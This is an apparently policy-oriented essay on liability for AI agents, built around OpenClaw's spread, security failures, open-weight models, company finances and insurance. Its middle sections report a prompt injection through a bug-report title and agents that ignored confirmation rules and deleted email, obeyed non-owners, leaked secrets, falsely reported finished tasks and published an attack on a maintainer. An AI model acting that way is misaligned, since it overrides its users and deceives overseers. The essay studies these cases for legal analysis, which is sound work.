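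OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that it collected 80,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days, and more than 260,000 by March. A star is a kind of bookmark, so it shows interest rather than use. The project was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and finally OpenClaw.

Nobody seems to know how many people use OpenClaw. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies in early April. By the summer, the project itself was claiming 4.5 million new agents a week in the announcement of its new foundation, but that figure doesn't show how many of those agents people kept using.

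*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) counts 933 contributors to the version released on 30 August, 569 of them new to the project. One person started OpenClaw, but a victim who blamed a flaw in its code might now have to work out which of several hundred contributors introduced it.

### Security failures and harm to users

OpenClaw is most useful when it has access to everything its user does online, which also makes mistakes more damaging. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that some users left the control page for their agent open to the internet. Anyone who found the page could read the user's private messages and copy the passwords and keys the agent used. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of servers exposed this way in a quick search.

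Other problems came from skills, add-ons that people share through a public site called ClawHub. Li reports that by February a review had found 341 malicious skills, which had compromised over 9,000 installations. OpenClaw later announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to make skills more secure.

Small projects built around OpenClaw also had security failures. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said AI had written all its code. Security researchers soon found a database key in the site's public source code. The key exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, and anyone with it could also rewrite the posts that agents were reading and acting on.

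Even experts had trouble controlling the agent. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The approval step was only a request to the model. A harness that blocked every deletion until the user clicked a button would have been safer.

OpenClaw's early history gives some reason to doubt that hobbyists will be careful just because their own files are at risk. Its users were risking their own messages and passwords, yet James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, thought far too many installed it without isolating it from the rest of their computer. Many probably didn't understand the danger, and as with homebuilt planes, liability alone wouldn't have changed that.

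### Harm to strangers

Some of the harm fell on people who had never chosen to use OpenClaw. In early 2026, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers were using an AI model to sort these reports, and the model followed the instruction. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers. Because a criminal misused OpenClaw here, the case is weak evidence of how careful its ordinary users were.

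A case from February 2026 matches the clinic example more closely. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh's character and motives.

According to Shambaugh's account, the person running the agent later made contact but stayed anonymous. The operator described the agent as a social experiment and denied telling it to write the attack. The operator also said the agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

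This was probably the second arrangement, so companies with money were involved and may have had payment records. Shambaugh could have asked a court to order them to identify the operator. But that takes time and legal fees, and it might have been hard to show enough financial loss to justify them. So a victim can struggle to find an operator even when the model runs on a company's servers.

Li describes another case in which an OpenClaw agent escalated its user's dispute with an insurance company, and the insurer reopened an investigation. The result may have been good for the user, but Li is concerned that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because such agents leave few records and can behave differently each time. A victim who has to prove negligence would face the same problem.

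These anecdotes show what can happen, but nobody has measured how often OpenClaw agents harm strangers compared with agents that companies run.

### What researchers found when they tested it

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw under more controlled conditions. They set up six agents, each with its own storage and access to email and the chat service Discord. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

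Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and wasted computing resources in endless loops. Some spread false accusations to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

One agent tried to protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. As at the clinic, the damage was far out of proportion to the task.

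The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to help forge an email, and others rejected attempts to manipulate them. The agents were less independent than their publicity suggested. People started most of their actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

The study was a search for weaknesses, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user's agent would fail. All six agents used the same harness with very few restrictions, and two of them used a leading company's model, so the study also didn't compare safe corporate agents with dangerous hobbyist ones. An agent's safety depends only partly on its model, and in the second arrangement the user is responsible for much of the rest.

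### Who owns OpenClaw now

OpenClaw is no longer a one-person project. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger* that OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Steinberger wrote on his personal blog, steipete.me, that OpenClaw would stay open source and move to a foundation.

That foundation is now a US non-profit with full-time staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions and also leads a team at OpenAI that works on improvements the two organisations share.

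A victim now has an organisation to sue, with a known address and at least some money. But donors don't normally have to pay a charity's debts, so OpenAI's support alone doesn't make it liable for the foundation's debts. A victim might argue that OpenAI effectively controls the project through Steinberger. The foundation would presumably reply that it is independent, and it says OpenAI has promised to respect that independence. Even if a court closed the foundation, people could keep using and changing the code, as they did with BitTorrent.

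Large companies have also started building products on OpenClaw. Nvidia offers a version that installs with Nvidia's open models and added security software, and Microsoft has used OpenClaw's code in Scout, an agent for businesses.

This is the reverse of displacement, because the technology started with a hobbyist and then spread to companies that can pay for harm. Security experts had expected something like it. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said it was good that hobbyists were trying such agents first, because businesses could learn from their failures. Those failures could still harm strangers in the meantime.

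### How well open-weight models can replace closed ones

Moving to the third arrangement means giving up the best closed models. One way to measure the loss is by the time since a closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this gap at about three months as of 3 December 2026. The table compares this with other estimates.

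| What the estimate covers | Open-weight models | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Overall ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |
| Overall ability, September 2026 | Average gap | About 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | Best available | About 4.4 months |
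| Hacking and other cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The September figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of them compare models that the public can use, so the gap with companies' unreleased models may be larger.

If liability made companies withdraw an ability that only the newest models have, and these gaps persisted, hobbyists could get it from an open-weight model a few months later. They would wait longer for an ability that depends on hacking skill, such as finding the flaw in the clinic's booking software. They would have an immediate substitute for tasks that older models can already do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's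 rapid revenue growth.

The gaps would widen if liability or a ban stopped developers from publishing new models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

#### Price and hardware

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model at the start of September scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. An open model also came within two points of Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has a reason to choose comparisons that favor open models, but the prices are public.

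These prices are for using the model on someone else's computers. Running it at home is much harder. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. Even if compression reduced each to half a byte, the model would need about 550 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Only about 55 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes the model faster, but the computer still has to store all of them.

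A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold a model about 6% as large as Ergo, or smaller in practice, because other programs need memory too. A model that small could probably book an ordinary appointment. It would be less likely than Ergo to find a way into the booking system, though it might make more clumsy mistakes.

People who want to use a strong open-weight model therefore usually have to rent computing power or pay a hosting company to run it for them. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

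When a model runs on a hosting service, the hosting company replaces the model's developer in day-to-day control. It can close the user's account, and it normally knows who is paying. The purest form of the third arrangement, in which only the user can stop the agent, is therefore currently available mainly to people who use weaker models or have expensive hardware.

### What attackers are using

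Criminals already find open-weight models good enough for some of their work. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were taking harnesses that security professionals had designed to test defences and combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

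The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools they could already have obtained. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

This is good evidence that people whom courts can't easily reach can run capable agents, but not that displacement has occurred, because the criminals didn't take over work that a careful company had dropped. They also don't depend on open-weight models, since resellers give them access to companies' models. Krebs on Security describes an apparently unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries.

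The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers. If resellers are common, the second arrangement protects less than it appears to, because the developer's records identify the reseller instead of the attacker.

### Whether fear of liability caused the growth

Under the displacement claim, OpenClaw would have succeeded because companies held back their agents for fear of lawsuits and a hobbyist filled the gap. Steinberger did say he built it because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed.

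The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Companies were already selling agents when OpenClaw appeared, and Krebs on Security notes that Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could do many of the same things. California's ban on blaming the AI took effect a few weeks before OpenClaw became popular, but there is no sign that companies withdrew agents because of it.

OpenClaw added more initiative and fewer limits. Two security experts told Goldman that people were excited because it had no restrictions and they could customise it as they liked. In its announcement, the foundation also advertises control, promising an agent that runs on the user's own machine and answers only to the user. Novelty must have helped too, since Moltbook was widely covered for a few weeks.

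Liability could still have played an indirect part. Companies may have limited their own agents partly because they feared being sued, and those limits gave OpenClaw its appeal. But a company would have other reasons not to sell an agent that deletes people's email, such as keeping its customers. These motives are hard to separate without companies' internal records.

### Why Anthropic restricted outside harnesses

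Anthropic's treatment of OpenClaw is a better test, because a company with money made it harder to use its model in the second arrangement. Many people had been running OpenClaw on Claude through a monthly subscription. Early in 2026, Anthropic changed its servers so that several outside harnesses stopped working with these subscriptions. It added the restriction to its terms of service in February and extended it to all outside harnesses in April.

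Anthropic gave cost as its reason. The Next Web (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at API prices, on a subscription that cost $200 a month. The company said it had designed its subscriptions for a different pattern of use and wanted to prioritize customers using its own products.

Companies don't always give their real reasons, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) adds that AI labs also want to control how people use their models. But Anthropic still let the same people use Claude with OpenClaw if they paid a higher price, billed per request, which would have made little sense if its main worry had been lawsuits.

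In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, but in June it suspended the plan about two hours after saying it had taken effect. The dispute was about who would pay for computing, and liability doesn't seem to have come up.

### Where the users went

The April change made OpenClaw much more expensive for some people. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports costs of $25 to $50 a day for its author. That is roughly $750 to $1,500 a month, or about four to seven times the price of a $200 subscription.

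Such users could pay the higher price, give up the agent, or switch to another company's model or an open-weight one. If an open-weight model cost 30% as much for the same work, the Forrester author's bill would fall to between $225 and $450 a month, which is still more than the old subscription.

Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes Anthropic's new limits on Claude as an opening for OpenAI, which tried to win unhappy users over to Codex, its coding agent. Users who switched moved from one rich company to another, so the switch would not have left a victim worse off.

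There don't seem to be any public data on how many users chose each option, so the break-even test still lacks a figure for how much dropped work moves to people who can't pay.

The episode probably also understates how many people would switch to open-weight models under strict liability, because only one company changed its terms in April and its customers could turn to its competitors. A liability law would raise costs for every company with money at once, and hosting companies might escape it. But the price increase after April was very large. Liability would add much less to the cost of most tasks unless the expected harm from an agent were several times the cost of running it.

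## Whether the large AI companies could pay

The displacement claim assumes that the companies driven out by liability could have paid for the harm. They could easily pay for an accident like the one at the clinic. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so it takes in $200,000 in under three minutes. But an AI agent might cause a disaster costing billions or trillions of dollars.

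### A $20 billion judgment

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout examined which AI companies could absorb a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, though a few companies combine several of them.

Trout found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion judgment. Among the start-ups, it would probably bankrupt Cohere and Mistral, whose annualised revenues were about $100 million and $30 million. Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money, if the accident didn't scare off their investors.

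Those figures date from around July 2025. The leading start-ups have grown enormously since, so the table gives later figures for them and keeps Trout's for Google and Meta.

| | Revenue | Profit or loss | Assets and debts | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Operating loss of about $13.5 billion that quarter | Expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 | $1.25 trillion |
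| Anthropic | $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Operating loss of $567 million that quarter | $131 billion on hand, before a share sale that raised over $100 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $7.6 billion from AI in the third quarter of 2026 | Operating profit for the whole company that quarter | $15.9 billion in cash and $29.1 billion of debt in March 2026, before it sold shares to the public | $250 billion for xAI in February 2026 |
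| Google and Meta | Hundreds of billions a year each | Highly profitable | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Trillions each |

Anthropic would now pass the test. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the $131 billion figure, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports the later share sale. A $20 billion judgment would take less than a tenth of the two sums combined. Google could probably raise $20 billion even if it had no cash to spare, since in June it announced plans to raise four times that amount for its AI expansion (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

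It is less clear that OpenAI could pay. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and Dina reports that it has had to give investors more time to complete a $20 billion funding round. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). So OpenAI was struggling to raise the amount in Trout's test even without a disaster.

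OpenAI's investors have covered losses of about $20 billion before. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts the company's operating loss for 2025 at $20.9 billion. But investors funded that loss in the hope of building a bigger business, which paying accident victims would not do. OpenAI could probably pay $20 billion if its investors stayed confident, but perhaps not if they lost confidence.

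### Why a valuation is not money for victims

A listed company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. That wealth belongs to the shareholders, and the company can't spend it. To turn some of it into cash, the company has to sell new shares, and after an accident it would probably have to sell them at a lower price.

Suppose a company has $50 billion in cash and a business that investors value at $950 billion, and a court orders it to pay $200 billion for an accident. If investors still think the business is worth $950 billion, the company can raise the missing $150 billion by selling about 16% of itself. But if the accident convinces them that the product is unsafe and the business is now worth only $100 billion, nobody will invest $150 billion to own part of it. The company goes bankrupt, and its cash and business together provide at most $150 billion.

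Victims would also have to share that money. Secured lenders are paid first, and suppliers can claim for broken contracts. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI's commitments total $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If suppliers in the example claimed $100 billion alongside the victims' $200 billion, the victims would get $100 billion, half of what the court awarded.

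Much of a start-up's value also lies in its software and its staff's expertise, which are harder to sell than a data centre. Trout notes that California doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so some of them could leave before the start-up found a buyer.

A company's valuation can still deter it from taking risks, just as future profits can deter a start-up. An accident that destroyed the business in the example would cost its owners $1 trillion, even if the victims collected little.

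### Keeping AI liabilities in a separate company

One large AI company, xAI, has been legally separated from its parent's money. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 through a triangular merger, in which the buyer acquires a company through an intermediary and keeps it as a subsidiary. xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities stayed with xAI, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026).

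The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. In principle, someone harmed by an xAI agent could collect from xAI's assets but not from SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Trout had treated Elon Musk's personal fortune as one reason to think xAI could pay a large judgment. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts.

SpaceX's use of a triangular merger to buy xAI doesn't show that it was worried about AI agents. Such mergers are common, and this one also deferred tax for xAI's shareholders and avoided early repayment of its debts. A corporate lawyer told Reuters that protecting shareholders from liability is "a key reason" to buy a business through a subsidiary, but xAI brought other legal problems, including a European investigation into sexualised fake images made with its chatbot, Grok.

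xAI may not stay legally separate from SpaceX. In May, Musk said that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026), and in July it took the name SpaceXAI. Changing a company's name doesn't change who owes its debts. In August, Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) still described xAI as a subsidiary. If SpaceX absorbs xAI completely, it will normally take on xAI's liabilities.

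A separate subsidiary doesn't protect a parent company from claims over the parent's own conduct. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent that directly runs a polluting plant is liable for the pollution, and a victim might make a similar argument if SpaceX's own staff ran the agents. SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into the Grok images could expose it to lawsuits and liability, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

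A subsidiary worth $250 billion could pay far larger claims than a shell company with $100 in the bank. There is no public sign that any leading AI company has moved its agents into a company with almost no assets.

### Developers whose money is abroad

Even a rich developer can be judgment-proof if its money is abroad. The United States and China, for example, have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. An American who wins a judgment against a Chinese developer would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce it. Courts there have sometimes agreed, as one in Wuhan did in 2017, but a victim with a $200,000 claim might not think it worth trying.

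If the developer has customers in the victim's country, a court there can order those customers to pay the victim what they owe the developer. But a developer that only publishes an open-weight model may have no customers or property there.

Liability can therefore move risk in another way. Suppose a US company and a Chinese company both publish models that hobbyists use, and the US makes developers strictly liable for accidents involving their models. The US company might stop publishing, while the Chinese company, which has no assets to seize in the US, keeps publishing. If the hobbyists switch to the Chinese model, their victims lose the only defendant who could pay, even though the hobbyists are no poorer or less careful than before.

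Plaintiffs could still sue a US hosting company that runs the Chinese model, so the problem is worst when people run the model on their own computers.

### Disasters that no company could pay for

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) uses two past disasters to illustrate how much harm AI might do. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman argues that no AI company could cover damages on that scale.

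Friedman now looks too pessimistic about a disaster the size of Katrina. Anthropic could pay $125 billion from its cash, although it would have to give up much of its expansion. But Friedman is right about the pandemic. The combined valuation of OpenAI and Anthropic is $2.65 trillion, about a sixth of the pandemic's cost.

AI companies acknowledge such dangers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

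### Whether inability to pay is the main problem

Friedman and Gabriel Weil both see inability to pay for a catastrophe as a central reason why companies take too little care. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion would have an expected gain of $50 billion and an expected loss of only $1 million, so it would release the system, even though Weil considers this a bad bet for the world.

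Trout held a similar view in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* but has since concluded that competition and overconfidence matter more. Preventing a rare disaster doesn't win customers, and an unprofitable start-up is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than by losing a lawsuit. Trout doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents.

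Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future superhuman systems as evidence of neglect. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence suggests companies do too little about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show why. A company that ignored disasters because it could never pay for them might behave the same way.

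The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Trout's test stops at $20 billion because it is about what insurers could cover, while Friedman and Weil are mainly concerned about much larger losses. A company that could easily pay $20 billion might still have little financial reason to prevent a $16 trillion disaster. Friedman also names competition as a cause of the problem, and Weil accepts that liability alone would have less effect on developers who don't believe in the risk.

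Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could profit from the article's proposal to make leading developers insure against catastrophes. According to the article, the company did not fund the research. The article's finding that the richest developers could pay $20 billion weakens one common argument for compulsory insurance, but Trout expects insurers to help correct two other problems, competition and overconfidence.

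If Trout is right, strict liability would do less to make large companies prevent catastrophes than Shavell's model predicts. Less care would then be lost if agents moved from these companies to hobbyists, because the companies' care would not have come from fear of lawsuits.

### Making companies pay for disasters that didn't happen

Weil's solution is to add punitive damages, a payment on top of the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. In AXRP's interview, Weil describes a calculation that works roughly like this:

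1. Estimate the chance that releasing the system would cause a disaster too large to insure or to sue over.
2. Multiply that chance by the harm the disaster would do.
3. Divide the result among the smaller accidents for which the company can pay. Accidents whose prevention would also make the disaster less likely get a larger share.

Suppose a company's agents have a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster by breaking into other people's systems. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If the agents also cause five accidents like the clinic's each year, the court would add $200,000 to the damages in each case. The company would pay for the risk of disaster even if the disaster never happened. The court would not add anything to the damages when an agent booked the wrong day, because preventing that mistake would do little to prevent the break-ins.

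The main objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, the extra payment could be $200,000 under the first estimate and $200 million under the second. Weil replies that juries don't have to be exact, as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low. Regulators would need to know even more, because they would have to decide both how large the risk is and what companies should do about it.

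Juries could easily overestimate the danger, though, because they would see only systems that had already failed. Weil recognises this risk and says juries should consider what the developer ought to have known at the time.

US law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's loss. The Supreme Court has suggested that they should rarely reach ten times that loss. In the clinic's case, that would usually keep them below $2 million, however great the risk of disaster.

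Punitive damages could also increase displacement. In the clinic example, the large company expects to pay $2 in damages per careful task under strict liability. Adding $200,000 to each judgment raises that to $4. The hobbyist still can't lose more than $5,000, so the hobbyist's expected payment stays the same, and being unable to pay becomes a larger cost advantage.

### Making other AI companies pay the rest

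Friedman would keep the ordinary liability rules and add shared residual liability, under which the other frontier AI companies would cover whatever the responsible company couldn't pay. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds in the US, through which insurers help pay the claims that a failed insurer owes.

Suppose a court orders a company to pay $125 billion for a disaster, and the company runs out of money after paying $40 billion. The other companies would owe the remaining $85 billion, split according to how risky each one is. A formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue determines that risk. A company responsible for 40% of the measured risk would pay $34 billion, and one responsible for 10% would pay $8.5 billion.

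Friedman expects this to make companies watch each other, because a competitor's accident could cost them billions. They might agree on safety standards, pay for outside audits or share tools for controlling their models. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

One objection is that companies will take more risks if their competitors have to pay for the harm they cause. This is less of a problem if the competitors pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has, because that company then has as much to lose as it does now. But Friedman worries that bankrupting a company could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. The competitors could instead start paying before the company runs out of money and treat their payments as a loan to it, although this would give the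 company less reason to be careful.

The other companies also might not have the money. A disaster that ruined one AI company could frighten investors away from all of them, just when they needed to raise billions. The whole industry would struggle to pay for a $16 trillion disaster.

Friedman's plan applies when a frontier AI company is liable. If a hobbyist caused the disaster with an open-weight model, the frontier companies would owe nothing unless a court also held the model's developer liable. The plan could also shift risky deployment to actors who cannot pay, because a frontier company can't control how much its competitors' accidents will cost it and might leave the market.

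### The sizes of harm for which displacement matters

The table compares a company that could pay up to $200 billion with the hobbyist who has $5,000. It assumes that victims sue and that the court can reach both defendants.

| Harm | Share the company could pay | Share the hobbyist could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| $200,000 | 100% | 2.5% |
| $20 billion | 100% | Almost nothing |
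| $125 billion | 100% | Almost nothing |
| $16 trillion | 1.25% | Almost nothing |

Either this company or the hobbyist could pay for a $2,000 accident, so moving an agent from one to the other makes no difference there. For an accident costing between $5,000 and $200 billion, the company could pay in full but the hobbyist couldn't. The upper limit is the most the company could pay, so for a start-up with $50 million it is $50 million. Victims of a larger accident would go partly unpaid even if the agent stayed with the start-up.

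Neither the company nor the hobbyist could pay for a $16 trillion disaster, but the company has more to lose. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster, the expected harm is $16 million. The hobbyist would spend half a cent to remove that risk, while the company would spend up to $200,000, or perhaps $1 million if its owners would also lose a business worth $1 trillion.

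Displacement would therefore weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, but that incentive is already much too weak. Even if every agent stayed with a company this rich, the threat of paying damages would justify spending only about 1% of what preventing such a disaster is worth to society.

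## Rules meant to keep someone who can pay responsible

Large AI companies could pay for most accidents, but many people who run agents themselves could not. Lawmakers could bar anyone without money or insurance from running a risky agent, or make someone richer cover the shortfall. They could also use criminal penalties or other measures that deter people with no money.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

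A financial responsibility requirement can be an asset minimum, which lets people run an agent only if they own at least a set amount. Compulsory insurance is more flexible because poorer people can also run one if they insure the difference. Shavell compared these rules in his article on asset requirements, assuming strict liability and premiums equal to the expected cost of claims.

An asset minimum shuts out the people who would take the least care, but it doesn't make anyone more careful. In the earlier example, an agent could cause a $1,000,000 loss, and only deployers with at least $600,000 used strong safeguards. A $600,000 minimum would leave only those deployers.

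Compulsory insurance can lead poorer deployers to take more care. Suppose the law requires assets and insurance cover totaling $1,000,000, and the insurer can check a deployer's safeguards. A deployer with $100,000 then faces the full cost of the risk, mostly through the premium. Including the cost of safeguards, its total cost is $50,000 with no safeguards, $25,000 with basic ones and $19,000 with strong ones. It therefore chooses strong safeguards and runs only agents worth at least $19,000. Without the requirement, it would use no safeguards and run any agent worth more than $5,000.

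The result is worse if the insurer can't check whether a deployer uses safeguards. A deployer with $180,000 would use basic safeguards if uninsured. Even at the lower premium for deployers with basic safeguards, about $17,000, it would have only $163,000 left to lose. That is below the $167,000 at which basic safeguards start to pay for themselves, so the deployer drops them, and the insurer has to charge about $43,000. The insurance requirement still discourages low-value uses, but each agent that remains is more dangerous.

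Shavell shows that the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset minimum when insurers can observe how much care a company takes, but either rule may be better when they can't. If the potential victims are the company's own customers, such requirements tend to do more harm than good, because customers already have a reason to pay more for safety.

Evidence from driving supports the worry about insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared US states between 1970 and 1998 and found that an increase in insured drivers led to more road deaths. LawAI, a research institute, describes car insurers more favourably, noting that they offer safety training and use telematics devices, which record how someone drives. These devices were rare before 1998, so both accounts could be right. Insurance may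 have become better for safety as insurers became able to observe how carefully people drive.

### Who gets shut out

Some people with few assets should be allowed to take part. In one of Shavell's examples (reading his units as thousands of dollars), an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain $5,000 from it, and the other third would gain $15,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so only those who would gain $15,000 should go ahead.

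A $50,000 asset minimum deters everyone who would gain only $5,000, because anyone rich enough to qualify expects to lose at least $5,000. But it also excludes people who would gain $15,000 and own less than $50,000. Compulsory insurance for the full harm admits anyone who can pay the $10,000 premium, and only people who would gain $15,000 want to buy it. It still excludes people with less than $10,000, so the best requirement may be lower than the harm an accident would cause.

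Paying for insurance is mainly a problem for individuals, because companies can often borrow to pay a premium. Suppose a student with $2,000 runs an agent that sorts photographs and has no internet access. The expected harm might be $1 a year, but an insurer would spend far more than that to check the agent and issue a policy. A law could exempt agents that can't send messages, spend money or log in to other systems, but someone would have to check that exempt agents lacked those abilities.

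### What AI insurance covers in 2026

For years, ordinary business insurance covered many AI accidents because the policies didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI" and are starting to end it, as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create text, images or code, which includes the models behind today's agents.

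Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three new clauses. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The second applies only to a company's products and finished work. The third, whose wording appears in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It would matter in a case like the blog post that an OpenClaw agent published about Scott Shambaugh.

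The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion of AI claims for professional and directors' liability policies. According to *The coverage gap*, AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that other insurers cap AI payouts below the policy's overall limit, or pay only if the customer has disclosed how it uses and controls AI.

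Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expected rapid adoption but said customers may prefer policies without them. In the clinic example, the exclusions might make no difference. Standard US general liability policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so they probably wouldn't have covered the wrecked database anyway.

For other accidents, an exclusion can make a company judgment-proof even though its assets haven't changed. Suppose a company has $2 million in assets and a $10 million liability policy, and its agent causes $8 million in injuries. The policy would normally cover the full amount, but if it excludes AI, the victims can collect at most $2 million. The owners might take more care, though, because their own $2 million is now at risk. Shavell makes the related point that banning liability insurance can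 make risk-averse people more careful.

#### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. In their public materials, Munich Re emphasises models whose performance gets worse over time, while Armilla, a specialist AI insurance firm, emphasises false outputs and broader liability. Leung and colleagues coded what insurers say publicly, so their results overstate what a victim could count on collecting.

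Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of insurance per organisation, including for autonomous agents. The maximum would cover the clinic's loss 125 times over, but only 0.125% of a $20 billion disaster.

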